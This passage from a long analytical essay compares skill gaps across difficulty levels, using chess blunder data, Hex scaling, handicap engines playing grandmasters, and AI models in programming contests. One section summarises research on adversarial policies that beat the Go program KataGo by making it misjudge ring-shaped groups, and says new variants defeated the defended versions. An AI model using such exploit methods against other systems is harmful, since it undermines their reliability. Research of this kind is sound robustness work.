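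Their theory treats skill as the greatest complexity that a player can evaluate without error. Beyond that limit, the player's estimate of a move's value becomes noisier as complexity rises. Suppose two players have limits of 10 and 20, and a winning move is worth 10 points more than the minimum either player would accept. At a complexity of 10, neither player ever rejects the winning move after examining it. At 25, the weaker player wrongly rejects it 25% of the time and the stronger one 2%. At 110, both reject it about 46% of the time. So in this model too, the percentage-point gap between the players' error rates widens and then narrows as complexity rises, and the Lichess data appear to come from the range where it widens.

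Salant and Spenkuch (2024) tested the measure of difficulty itself in a later version, *Complexity and Satisficing*. They asked nearly 4,000 chess players to judge whether particular endgame moves won, drew or lost. Accuracy fell as the forced checkmate became more distant and as the opponent had more possible replies. The number of moves available to the player mattered much less. In the 2022 data, it had almost no relation to mistakes when the shares of winning, drawing and losing moves were held constant.

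Some endgame positions occurred thousands of times in the online games, so Anderson and colleagues could plot blunders against rating for each one. Stronger players blundered less in most of the common positions they show, but in several the blunder rate hardly changed with rating, and in several others it rose. The stronger players had no strategic reason to blunder in those positions, because each was a forced win and the worst possible result was a draw. They also weren't just moving too fast, because the same positions stood out when Anderson and colleagues repeated the analysis on moves that took longer than the median of 0.735 seconds, by players with at least ten seconds left.

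These are crossovers, the only kind of pattern that no change of scale can remove. Anderson and colleagues compare them to children who first say "spoke", then learn the past-tense rule and say "speaked", and later return to "spoke". Similarly, a chess player who has learned a rule that usually works might do worse in an exceptional position than someone who doesn't know it. This explanation is plausible, but the data include too few very strong players in these positions to show whether performance improves again among the strongest players.

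### Thinking time

Stronger players lose much of their advantage when nobody has time to think. With ten seconds left for the rest of the game, blunder rates in the online data ranged from about 5% for the strongest group to 7.5% for the weakest, a ratio of 1.5. As the clock approached zero, the rate rose to about 11% for every group, and the gap almost disappeared. Much of chess skill depends on having at least a few seconds to think.

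Players blundered on about 4% of the moves they made almost instantly and on more than 8% of those that took over three seconds. They seem to have spent longer on positions they recognized as hard, but the extra time didn't fully make up for the difficulty, so thinking longer probably didn't make them play worse.

Stronger players also have a smaller advantage over a whole game when play is fast. *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007) found that differences in skill predicted results less well as time limits tightened, both on an online server and in world championship matches. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* found that the advantage also shrank in blitz tournaments, where each player has five minutes for the game, though it shrank less among stronger players. Even so, blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings, so faster play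 leaves the ranking of players mostly unchanged.

Grandmasters also make larger errors when they have less time. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) compared 20 grandmasters in slow games, with an average of three minutes per move, and in blitz games against the same opponents, with 7.5 seconds per move. A chess program measured how much worse each move was than the best one, in pawns. The average loss per move rose from 0.20 pawns in slow games to 0.38 in blitz, and 18 of the 20 players did worse in blitz.

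The evidence is mixed on whether weaker or stronger players gain more from extra time. Salant and Spenkuch found that titled players' mistakes fell by more than untitled players' when both had longer to decide. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, found no systematic difference between weaker and stronger players in the effects of time pressure, but everyone in their main sample was rated at least 2500. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, studied about 12,800 moves from a single position in which looking ahead raised the estimated chance of winning by 15 percentage points. They found that longer games improved the weaker players' moves much more, because the stronger players already chose well in the fastest games.

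These results are compatible if extra time works like a reduction in difficulty. A little more time lets a strong player pull ahead when even that player needs to calculate, but more time mainly helps the weaker player catch up when the strong player sees a good move at once. An earlier laboratory experiment reviewed by Vidulich and Tsang fits this account. Two groups of players, with average ratings of 2194 and 1836, thought aloud for five minutes per position. In easy positions, the stronger players finally chose the first move they had mentioned 73% of the time, compared with 50% for the weaker players. In difficult positions, the stronger players were no more likely than the weaker ones to keep their first move (22% versus 25%).

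Kuperwajs and colleagues examined only two positions closely, and in one of them looking ahead did not help. Their result is evidence that extra time can favour weaker players, but weaker evidence that it usually does.

### Board size and computing power in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. A larger board makes the game harder without changing the rules. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used board size to vary difficulty separately from ability. Jones trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. An existing program plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones could set perfect play at a rating of zero and measure how far below it each network fell.

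In Hex, between random and perfect play, ten times as much computing power in training added about 500 Elo points on every board size. That is about twice the gain that Thompson and colleagues found for chess and Go programs, though they counted computing power used during play. A network with twice its opponent's computing power won about two-thirds of the time. Jones notes that the same result comes from a simple contest in which each side draws one random number per unit of computing power and the highest number wins. With ten times the computing power, however, the win rate is 91% in this contest, compared with 95% for a 500-point lead in Hex.

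Each step up in board size multiplied the computing power needed for perfect play by seven. Larger boards also left more room for skill. Jones says the gap between random and perfect play grew by 500 Elo points per step, although the fitted curve in the same paper implies about 270.

The fitted curve also predicts how the gap between a weaker network trained with, for example, 10¹³ arithmetic operations and a stronger one trained with 10¹⁴ changes with board size.

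| Board | Weaker network's rating | Stronger network's rating | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 0 (perfect) | 0 (perfect) | 0 |
| 6×6 | −350 | 0 (perfect) | 350 |
| 7×7 | −780 | −270 | 510 |
| 9×9 | −1,640 | −1,130 | 510 |

As the board gets larger, the stronger network's lead is zero while both networks play perfectly, grows once the weaker one starts to make mistakes, and then stays constant. Between 7×7 and 9×9 the game gets much harder for both networks, but the stronger one's expected score stays at 0.95. If the same curve held on larger boards, the lead would begin to shrink at about 11×11, where the weaker network would play no better than at random, and disappear at about 14×14. Jones did not test boards of that size.

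Hex has simple rules, and Jones cautions that these curves may be this smooth only in Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) mentions similar gains from computing power in Connect Four and Pentago, where players try to line up their pieces. The evidence that a lead keeps its size as the board grows comes only from Hex.

### Draws and the ceiling of chess

Most experts believe that perfect play from the starting position in chess leads to a draw. If so, players should draw more of their games as they approach perfection. The slow grandmaster games that Vidulich and Tsang analysed fit this expectation. Losers gave up an average of 0.39 pawns per move, while players in drawn games gave up only 0.13 with white and 0.08 with black. But inaccurate games can also end in draws. In drawn blitz games, the same players gave up 0.34 and 0.25 pawns per move, so their mistakes must often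 have cancelled out. The tournament players in Anderson and colleagues' data also blundered regularly in the most dangerous endgames with six or fewer pieces on the board, so people are still well short of perfect play.

Chess programs come closer to perfect play, but their draw rates are an unreliable measure of how close. In one season of the Top Chess Engine Championship, a contest between programs, the share of draws fell from 64.4% in a lower league (*Season 26 league 1 statistics*, 2024) to 59.4% one level below the final (*Season 26 premier division statistics*, 2024) and 52% in the final (*Season 26 superfinal statistics*, 2024). It was 47% in the next season's final (*Season 27 superfinal statistics*, 2025). The finalists drew least often, but they were unlikely to be the least accurate programs in the contest.

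The organizers choose the opening moves, which probably explains much of this. An opening that gives one side a large advantage produces fewer draws however well the programs play. Each pair of programs plays every opening twice, swapping colours, so two perfect players would split the points equally, with either two draws or one win each. We can therefore infer mistakes from an uneven total, but not from the draw rate. In the 100-game final of April 2026, the program Stockfish beat its challenger Reckless by 59 points to 41, according to *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026). That score corresponds to a lead of about 63 Elo points. The win was Stockfish's twelfth title in a row, as Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports. At least one of the two best programs that season was still making mistakes that the other could exploit.

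## Handicap chess between superhuman engines and humans

A top chess engine almost always beats a person in an ordinary game, so the result reveals little about how much stronger the engine is. Handicap games, in which the stronger side starts with fewer pieces, measure the gap as the amount of material the engine must give up to make the contest even. Chess players call this "giving odds", so an engine that gives knight odds starts without one of its knights.

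### An amateur against Stockfish

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023) reports a series of handicap games that the blogger titotal played against Stockfish 14. The blogger's estimated rating was about 1100, and Stockfish's was 3549. With equal material, the Elo formula gives titotal about one chance in 1.3 million.

| Stockfish's missing pieces | Usual value in pawns | Games | titotal's win rate |
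|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 9 | 10 | about 90% |
| Two bishops | 6 | 4 | about 50% |
| Rook | 5 | about 50 | about 2% |
| Knight | 3 | a few | 0% |

An even score with two extra bishops means the bishops made up for the whole rating difference of about 2,450 points, though four games is a very small sample. The extra rook helped far less, although players usually value a rook at only one pawn less than two bishops. A rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game. According to titotal, Stockfish could therefore play the opening as if material were equal, and it had usually won back much of the deficit before the extra rook mattered.

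titotal concluded that a large enough advantage in resources beats any level of intelligence. The post applies this to a conflict between people and AI, but concedes that the games reveal very little about how large the advantage would have to be. For chess, the general claim is surely right, since a player who starts a queen ahead and makes no serious mistake will beat any opponent. The win rates are less secure, because they depend on how well the engine plays when it is behind, and Stockfish is not designed for that.

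### Engines built for handicap play

Stockfish looks for the best move against an opponent who replies perfectly. When it is a queen down, every move loses to perfect replies, so it doesn't favour moves that are hard to answer. In a position from a game by the early program Kaissa, Black can either give up a rook for nothing or move the king, which allows a forced checkmate that is hard to find. Ordinary engines give up the rook because this postpones the loss, even though moving the king gives a better chance of saving the game, say 1% instead of 0.001%. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps to develop handicap engines, argued in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024) that giving up the rook amounts to resigning, whereas even a grandmaster might miss the checkmate.

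Kaufman's engines are versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, and anyone can play against them on Lichess. At first, the developers used a setting called contempt, which makes the program expect weaker replies. This worked fairly well with one knight missing, but the engines played worse as more pieces were removed, especially bishops. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the neural network seemed to treat the missing bishops as still on the board, and neglected the pawn weaknesses their absence created.

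The developers then trained networks specifically for handicap play. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, writes that the networks trained on knight-odds games between the earlier version and an engine that imitates strong human players. The imitating engine always had the full set of pieces, so the network learned to account for human mistakes from that side only. Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, reports 100,000 to 500,000 training games per network. The developers started from a network that already played very well, whereas training from scratch would have taken millions of games.

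The next improvement was to the search. As an engine examines more positions, it finds better moves for its opponent as well as for itself, until it is again preparing for perfect replies. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) keeps the imagined opponent fallible. After a set number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, the program records how often it has tried each reply, and from then on it picks replies at random in those proportions, even if some turn out to be bad. It still searches for its own best moves in the normal way. Joshi compared the two search methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

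| Positions searched per move | Win rate with ordinary search | Win rate with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, 25 times as much computation lowered the win rate by ten percentage points. The extra computation made the engine better at playing against someone who doesn't make mistakes, which is a different problem. Joshi's method added about 150 Elo points to the engines' results against people online.

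### Matches against grandmasters

Joshi writes that before 2023 even the best engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 when giving odds. The matches below took place in the following two years. Times are for the human player and exclude the extra time added per move, which was a few seconds except in Benjamin's match, where it was 30.

| Human player | Date | Missing piece | Minutes per game | Score, human first |
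|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara | March 2024 | Knight | 3 to 5 | 7–3 |
| Awonder Liang | December 2024 | Knight | 3 to 10 | 4.5–9.5 |
| Joel Benjamin | January 2025 | Knight | 60 | 4.5–3.5 |
| Fabiano Caruana | January 2025 | Knight | 3 | 0.5–8.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | May 2025 | Knight | 3 | 2–14 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | mid-2025 | Rook | 3 | 4.5–9.5 |

Navara faced the version that relied on contempt. Sadler (2024) reports in *GM David Navara* that Navara prepared by playing through more than 250 of the engine's games and setting himself five rules, which included keeping the king safe, exchanging queens when possible and keeping positions simple. Liang, who had almost the same rating (2687 against Navara's 2688), faced a specialized network nine months later. In the games with three minutes plus two seconds per move, Navara won four, drew one and lost one, while Liang drew four and lost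 six (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025). Taken at face value, these results put the specialized network about 430 Elo points above the earlier version, though sixteen games leave a wide margin of error.

Liang's other four games were slower, and he won one and drew three. Kaufman reports in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) that Benjamin, rated 2473, had an hour per game and won his match with two wins, five draws and one loss. The engine usually took one to two seconds per move. The day after that match ended, Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost eight blitz games at the same handicap and drew one.

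Nakamura's two points from sixteen games (12.5%) compare well with the results of other players in the world's top 50, who had scored only 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a win (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). He expected to do much better with an extra rook. He lost that match too, although he had the white pieces in eight of the fourteen games (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). He also drew a match of very fast games at queen odds.

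These results undermine titotal's estimate of how much material a person needs. By January 2025 the engine was scoring 81% at queen odds in one-minute games against players with Lichess ratings above 3000. Lichess ratings for such games are well above official ones. But titotal mentions no time limit, so the one-minute limit probably explains part of the difference from the amateur's 90%.

### The Jerusalem event and the value of time

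The best evidence about slow games comes from 29 November 2025, when 19 strong players met at a club in Jerusalem to play the engine online. Each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, with prize money for wins and draws. The engine moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, the engine won 18 of the 31 games at rook odds, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents' average rating was 2166, which gives it a performance rating of 2321, the rating that would predict this score against them.

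In blitz, the engine had already won 39 games, drawn 11 and lost 9 at rook odds against top-50 grandmasters with an average rating of 2714. That gives a performance rating of 2909, which is 588 points higher than in Jerusalem. People usually play around 500 points better in slow games than in blitz, according to most estimates, and Kaufman inferred that this difference is larger in handicap play.

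The data are too weak to support this. The margin of error on the 588-point difference is roughly 140 points either way, even if we treat the games as independent. The players in Jerusalem were also young (12 of the 17 at rook odds were aged between 12 and 23), and Kaufman suspects that their ratings were too low. If they were on average 100 points stronger than their ratings, the engine's performance rating was 2421 and the difference shrinks to 488 points. In the 17 games against titled players, who are the closest match for grandmasters, its performance rating was 2417. This puts the difference at 492 points, almost exactly the usual estimate.

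Kaufman has another explanation for the higher figure against titled players. The engine accepts early draws by repetition when it is far behind, and he says weaker players settle for these draws while stronger ones play on. But the untitled players in Jerusalem didn't draw more often. They drew 3 of their 14 games, while the titled players drew 5 of 17. Outdated ratings among the juniors seem at least as likely a cause.

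Even with plenty of time, the human players needed high accuracy to win. Lichess scores each player's moves against Stockfish's choices, and nobody in Jerusalem beat the engine with accuracy below 97%. Some players lost with 90% to 92%. The engine tended to reduce its disadvantage gradually until the human made one serious error that made the game close, and it then won as the human made further small errors. Kaufman estimates that in slow games a player rated about 2400 would break even at rook odds, and one rated about 2600 at knight odds.

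In *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat* (October 2025), Blass guessed that the largest handicap at which an engine could ever beat the best humans in slow games lies between two pawns and a knight. Blass also expected people to learn from their losses and do better in a rematch. Kaufman's team thinks rook odds will eventually be possible. No slow match between current engines and a top-ten player has tested either view.

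In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win a 30-game blitz match in which the engine lacked its queen and the human lacked only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the engine scored over 86% in the first 300 games, most of them with three minutes per player. Kaufman then added a second per move. Several grandmasters still failed before Jeffery Xiong, whose official blitz rating is above 2700, won by 20 points to 14. The next best player lost by 32 to 25, and no one else scored much above 30%. Beating the engine took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second per move helped considerably. In March 2026 Kaufman opened a second challenge, in which the engine starts without its two knights.

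### The rating value of a piece

An extra piece is worth more to a strong player than to a weak one. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimates of which players would be evenly matched when the stronger one gives up a knight.

| Stronger player's rating | Weaker player's rating | Value of the knight |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 1800 | 600 points |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 points |
| 1400 | 1100 | 300 points |
| 1100 | 900 | 200 points |

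Kaufman estimates that starting a knight ahead is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master, the title below grandmaster, and perhaps 50 points among average eight-year-olds. Beginners lose pieces so often that an extra piece at the start rarely decides the game, while a master who starts a knight ahead will usually still have the advantage thirty moves later.

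A toy model reproduces the pattern. It assumes that the difference in material at the end of an even game follows a bell curve, and that whoever is ahead wins. If the standard deviation is 15 pawns among beginners, who often lose pieces, a three-pawn head start gives a 58% chance of winning, equivalent to about 55 Elo points. If the standard deviation is 1.5 pawns among masters, the same head start gives a 98% chance, or about 650 points.

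Other estimates differ widely. In a table that one participant posted in Blass's discussion, a knight is worth 800 points and a rook 1,250. According to Leela Chess Zero's 2024 guide, each pawn's worth of material changes the engine's performance by only about 70 points, so giving up a queen instead of a knight would lower it by about 420. The engine in the guide was trained to play with missing pieces, so each additional loss should weaken it less.

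Kaufman's estimates also conflict with titotal's results. If a knight lets an 1100-rated player break even with someone rated 1400, two bishops should not be worth 2,450 points to a player of that strength. The most likely explanation is that Stockfish's rating of 3549 reflects its play from equal positions and greatly overstates how well it plays from lost ones. The number of rating points that extra material is worth therefore depends on the particular players and the time limit.

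### Why trading pieces helps the weaker player

titotal started the queen-odds games with 39 pawns' worth of material against Stockfish's 30, a lead of 30%. If both sides exchange all their bishops and knights, the totals fall to 27 and 18. The lead is still nine pawns, but it has grown to 50% of what the engine has left. For the same reason, Kaufman says that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is.

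Trades also make the game easier, because fewer pieces leave fewer ways to set a trap and fewer replies for the human to consider. The point gap therefore shrinks, as it does on easy test questions. In Jerusalem, the human winners simplified into winning endgames, while the engine won through deep complications that a master could usually work out with enough time.

The handicap engines therefore avoid most even trades and try to keep the position complicated. Sadler notes, however, that the engine often trades a piece if this leaves the opponent's remaining pieces with few useful moves. Material matters only if it can move to useful squares, and the engine sometimes uses its pawns to shut in an opponent's extra pieces.

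### Positions that superhuman programs misjudge

A program can be far stronger than any person overall and still misjudge positions that people understand. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* presents a blocked position in which white has extra pieces but can't break through. A human player can see that black only needs to keep moving the king back and forth to draw. Stockfish rates the position as winning for white until its search reaches the draw under the fifty-move rule, which ends games that go too long without a capture or pawn move. Leela Chess Zero also misjudges the position.

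These positions, known as fortresses, are rare. A commenter on the post explains that Stockfish's developers test every change in games between versions of the program, and that code for detecting fortresses has not added enough strength to justify its complexity. The commenter also thinks a slightly weaker version without the flaw would not be hard to build. If so, the weakness persists mainly because it affects the results of so few games.

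In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained a program specifically to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The program's most effective method leads KataGo to misevaluate groups of stones that form a closed ring. The attack worked even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move, so searching more positions was not an adequate defence. One of the researchers, an amateur Go player, learned the method and used it without computer help to win convincingly against a range of superhuman programs.

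This crossover resembles those in some chess endgames, except that a person can cause it on purpose. KataGo's ratings against ordinary opponents did not reflect it, because those opponents almost never steered the game into such positions.

KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the attack to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defence and two others. One alternated between finding new attacks and training against them, and the other replaced the network with a different type, a vision transformer. Training on examples protected the program against the original attack, but the researchers found new versions of the ring attack that beat all three defended systems.

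## Ratings of people, problems and AI models in programming contests

Codeforces, a website that holds frequent programming contests, rates problems on the same scale as people. In a typical round, contestants have about two hours to solve six or seven problems by writing short programs. The site accepts a program only if it passes every hidden test within a time limit.

The founder of Codeforces, who posts as MikeMirzayanov, designed its contestant ratings to work almost exactly like Elo ratings, counting a finish above another contestant as a win. *CodeElo* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI models on Codeforces problems, explains that a problem's rating is the contestant rating that gives an even chance of solving it. If ten contestants rated 2000 try a problem and five solve it, its rating is 2000. If nine solve it, its rating is about 1620.

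The Elo formula then predicts how often contestants rated 1600 and 2400 solve easier and harder problems.

| Problem rating | 1600 contestant solves | 2400 contestant solves | Point gap | Success ratio | Error ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1200 | 90.9% | 99.9% | 9 | 1.1 | 91 | 100 |
| 2000 | 9.1% | 90.9% | 82 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 2800 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 9 | 91 | 1.1 | 100 |

### Whether contestants follow the curve

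Codeforces sets each problem's rating so that the curve passes through 50% at roughly the right place. The curve's steepness is an assumption, with little evidence for or against it. A user called WasylF found that the formula fit the results of rounds 200 to 350 well, and that a small change improved the fit. But this tested how well the formula predicts who finishes above whom, not who solves which problems. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) comes closer to testing the latter. Its method of estimating ratings gave values similar to those from a straight line drawn from contestants' average solve rates. But an average over easy and hard problems can't show whether the hard ones separate people more sharply than the curve predicts, so that question is still open for human contestants.

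Contest conditions also affect a problem's rating, because it reflects the chance of solving the problem during a round, when contestants have limited time and other problems to solve. *Setting problem difficulties*, a post on the site, describes the last problem of a Division 3 round, a contest for lower-rated people. The problem was rated 2600, yet unofficial entrants rated 2600 finished the whole contest in about an hour. Few of the official contestants probably had much time left when they reached the last problem.

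People also choose which problems to try. *FAIR* (2025), a study of AI in programming contests, notes that live scoreboards influence the order in which contestants attempt problems. An easy problem that nobody tries early can therefore look hard. A problem's success rate also depends on which contestants are counted. In a Division 1 round in November 2026, 519 people competed, 11 submitted a solution to one of the hardest problems and one succeeded. The success rate was 9% among those who submitted and 0.2% among all contestants.

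Scoring also distorts comparisons between people and AI models. Harder problems earn more points, slow solutions and failed submissions lose points, and the rating depends on the final ranking. Quan and colleagues assumed that every model submitted its programs within the first minute, so models lost no points for time. They also limited models to eight attempts per problem, which may have lowered the ratings slightly. Codeforces restricts the use of AI in live contests, so researchers usually estimate a model's rating by inserting its score into the human standings afterwards. *Solvita* (2026), which describes an AI system for programming contests, uses this method and states that the result is not an official rating.

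### Gaps between AI models in 2025

Quan and colleagues tested 33 models on contests from May to November 2024. Two of the strongest were OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which does not. The success rates below are for single attempts.

| Problem ratings | o1-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Point gap | Success ratio | Error ratio | Odds ratio |
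|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (800 to 999) | 74.5% | 46.5% | 28 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Medium (1000 to 1299) | 42.8% | 11.0% | 32 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| Hard (1300 to 3500) | 11.7% | 1.0% | 11 | 12 | 1.1 | 14 |

The odds ratio quadruples from easy to hard problems, although the Elo curve predicts no change. The odds ratio between Claude and QwQ-32B-Preview, another model that reasons at length, also rises, from 1.5 to 4.9. At least when measured in odds, these models therefore differed more on harder problems than the curve predicts.

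Yet o1-mini's rating was 868 points above Claude's (1578 against 710), which predicts an odds ratio of about 150 at every difficulty. The actual odds ratio was less than a tenth of that, even on hard problems. The ratings reflect up to eight attempts per problem, which explains some of the gap between the predicted and actual ratios. The rest suggests that a single rating describes these models poorly. For example, o1-mini was rated 1906 in Division 3 contests and 1197 in contests open to everyone.

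Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, set their tiers much higher a few months later. Their easy tier included everything rated up to 2000, so it took in many problems that had counted as hard in CodeElo. These are the results of five of their models:

| Model | Rating | Easy (up to 2000) | Medium (2001 to 3000) | Hard (above 3000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 2116 | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% |
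| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1992 | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1442 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1006 | 28.2% | 5.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 592 | 9.9% | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek R1 led GPT-4o by 46 points on easy problems and by 10 on medium ones. DeepSeek R1 trailed o4-mini-high by 27 points on easy problems and by 44 on medium ones. As models improved, the widest gap between them shifted from easy to medium problems.

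Zheng and colleagues took the zeros in the last column as evidence of a significant gap between AI and the best people. The gap was real, since a few people solve such problems. But a person rated 2116 would have at most a 0.6% chance of solving any problem rated above 3000, so a score of zero is not evidence of a special barrier at that level.

The middle column is more surprising because GPT-4.1 mini solved 5.6% of the medium problems, when its rating of 1006 implied at most 0.3%. Its success fell more slowly with difficulty than a person's would. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on models from the chipmaker Nvidia, describes the same unevenness in one model, which sometimes solved very difficult problems but got stuck on relatively easy ones in the same contest. Its estimated rating was above 2600 in one contest and below 1000 in another, where it solved no problems in eight attempts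 at each.

Zheng and colleagues traced much of this to the kind of thinking a problem requires. Some problems are easy for anyone who knows the right technique and can program it correctly. On problems about segment trees, a standard way of storing data, o4-mini-high performed above human grandmaster level. Other problems require an insight that isn't in any textbook, though the program may then take only twenty lines. Most models' ratings fell below 1500 on these problems, many of which were about games. People's ratings varied less from one kind of problem to another. If a success rate combines problems that are easy for a model with others that are nearly impossible for it, the rate will fall slowly as the human-based rating rises, because that rating doesn't distinguish the two kinds.

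### The best models against the best people

A test in November 2026 used a problem of the kind that had defeated models in 2025. Two players take turns knocking out each other's pieces, and the solver must find a rule that predicts who will win. The winner of the round, rated 3659, was the only one of 519 contestants to solve it, and worked on nothing else for the last 39 minutes before succeeding. According to 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program after 12.5 minutes and Gemini 4 Neon after 15.5. Both programs gave the right answer in ten thousand small test cases and agreed with each other on six large ones, though the testers did not submit the programs to Codeforces. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no solution. It wrote a command to check its conjecture by brute force, but could not run it because it had no access to tools in this test.

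In major contests, AI quickly passed the best people on short, exact problems. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where teams of three students share a computer for five hours, set 12 problems at its world final in September 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 of them, enough for second place among the university teams. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that OpenAI's system solved all 12 under the same time limit.

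The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, took longer. An OpenAI system was in the 49th percentile in 2024 and ranked sixth against 330 people in 2025. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a specialized Nvidia system scored 535.4 out of 600 in August 2026, under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. The best of nearly 400 human contestants scored 498.27 (People's Daily Online, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026). The system's lead was only 6% of the available points, but the top student lost 1.6 times as many points as the system.

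AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, holds a final with two divisions. The algorithm division has problems with exact answers that require a lot of thought and relatively little programming. In the heuristic division, contestants work for many hours on one task with no known perfect answer, and the best score wins. In 2025, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, narrowly beat an OpenAI model in the ten-hour heuristic final. Later, an agent entered by Sakana AI, a Japanese company, finished ahead of all 804 human participants in a regular AtCoder heuristic contest.

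OpenAI won both finals in July 2026. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organizers chose a heuristic task meant to favour people, but OpenAI's model won easily. In the seven-hour algorithm final, the model solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best of the 12 human finalists scored 4,300.

That final also showed that people and AI can find different problems hard. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system solved problems A, B and C quickly but needed about three hours for D. No person solved C or E, but at least one solved D. Problem C was harder than D for the finalists but easier for the AI.

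People stayed ahead longest on exact problems that depend on an unfamiliar insight, not on the longest tasks. In 2025, OpenAI's model finished second in the ten-hour heuristic final, while the company's models weren't good enough to enter the shorter algorithm division. People lost their lead in both finals in the same week, however, so the two finals differed mainly in how close AI had come a year earlier. Heuristic contests also give credit for every small improvement, whereas exact problems give none for a nearly correct idea.

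### Ratings above every human's

An AI model that outranks every person in contest after contest will have a very high rating, but the number may depend more on the opponents than on the model. CodeElo's formula finds the rating r at which a contestant's expected ranking equals the actual ranking m:

$$m = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1+10^{(r-r_i)/400}}$$

Here n is the number of human opponents and rᵢ is the rating of opponent i. A model that takes first place (m = 1) against 12 people who are all rated 3,500 gets a rating of 3,917. First place against 1,000 people with that rating gives about 4,700. The margin of victory doesn't affect either rating, and if the model wins every contest against the same field, its average rating stays the same.

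Other rating methods can keep raising a consistent winner's rating, but they are limited by the same lack of evidence. Someone rated 4000 should beat an opponent rated 3500 about 95% of the time, and someone rated 4500 should do so 99.7% of the time. They should have the same chances of solving a problem rated 3500, the top of the range in CodeElo. Two models with true ratings of 4000 and 4500 would differ by only five percentage points on those problems, though the weaker one would fail 17 times as often. Telling them apart would take many problems, and a few faulty test cases or misread instructions could hide the difference.

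A rating of 4500 would therefore mean that the model almost always beats the strongest people at the kinds of problems in the contests. The rating would poorly predict which unsolved problems the model could solve, because that requires extending the curve beyond every problem that people have solved. AI models were already departing from the curve in the range with plenty of data from people.

Harder problems would help, as would direct contests between models. Another possible measure is how long people would have to work to match a model's result, much like a handicap in chess. Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to reach OpenAI's score in the 2026 heuristic final, but said the number was hard to predict.

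## Cognitive ability, job complexity and exceptional achievement

Psychologists compare whole jobs because most tasks at work have no difficulty rating like those of Codeforces problems. They calculate the correlation between people's scores on a test of general cognitive ability and measures of their job performance. The best-known claim in this research is that the correlation is higher in more complex jobs.

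### What a correlation measures

A correlation of 0 means that test scores tell an employer nothing about performance, and a correlation of 1 means that they predict it perfectly. With a correlation of 0.5, a worker whose test score is one standard deviation above average should perform half a standard deviation above average. But a correlation doesn't say how much output half a standard deviation is. If everyone in a factory makes between 98 and 102 parts a day, even a perfect correlation leaves a gap of only a few parts. The expected gap in output between two workers is

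$$\text{gap} = r \times SD_{\text{output}} \times d$$

where r is the correlation, SD is the spread of output among workers and d is the difference between their test scores in standard deviations. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, use the same product to estimate how much an employer gains by hiring people with higher scores.

The correlation r between ability scores and job performance also gives the probability that the higher scorer of two random workers is the better performer. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, that probability is ½ + arcsin(r)/π. Since 1998, psychologists have published estimates of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.22 for this correlation, which correspond to probabilities of 67%, 60% and 57%.

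### Correlations at five levels of job
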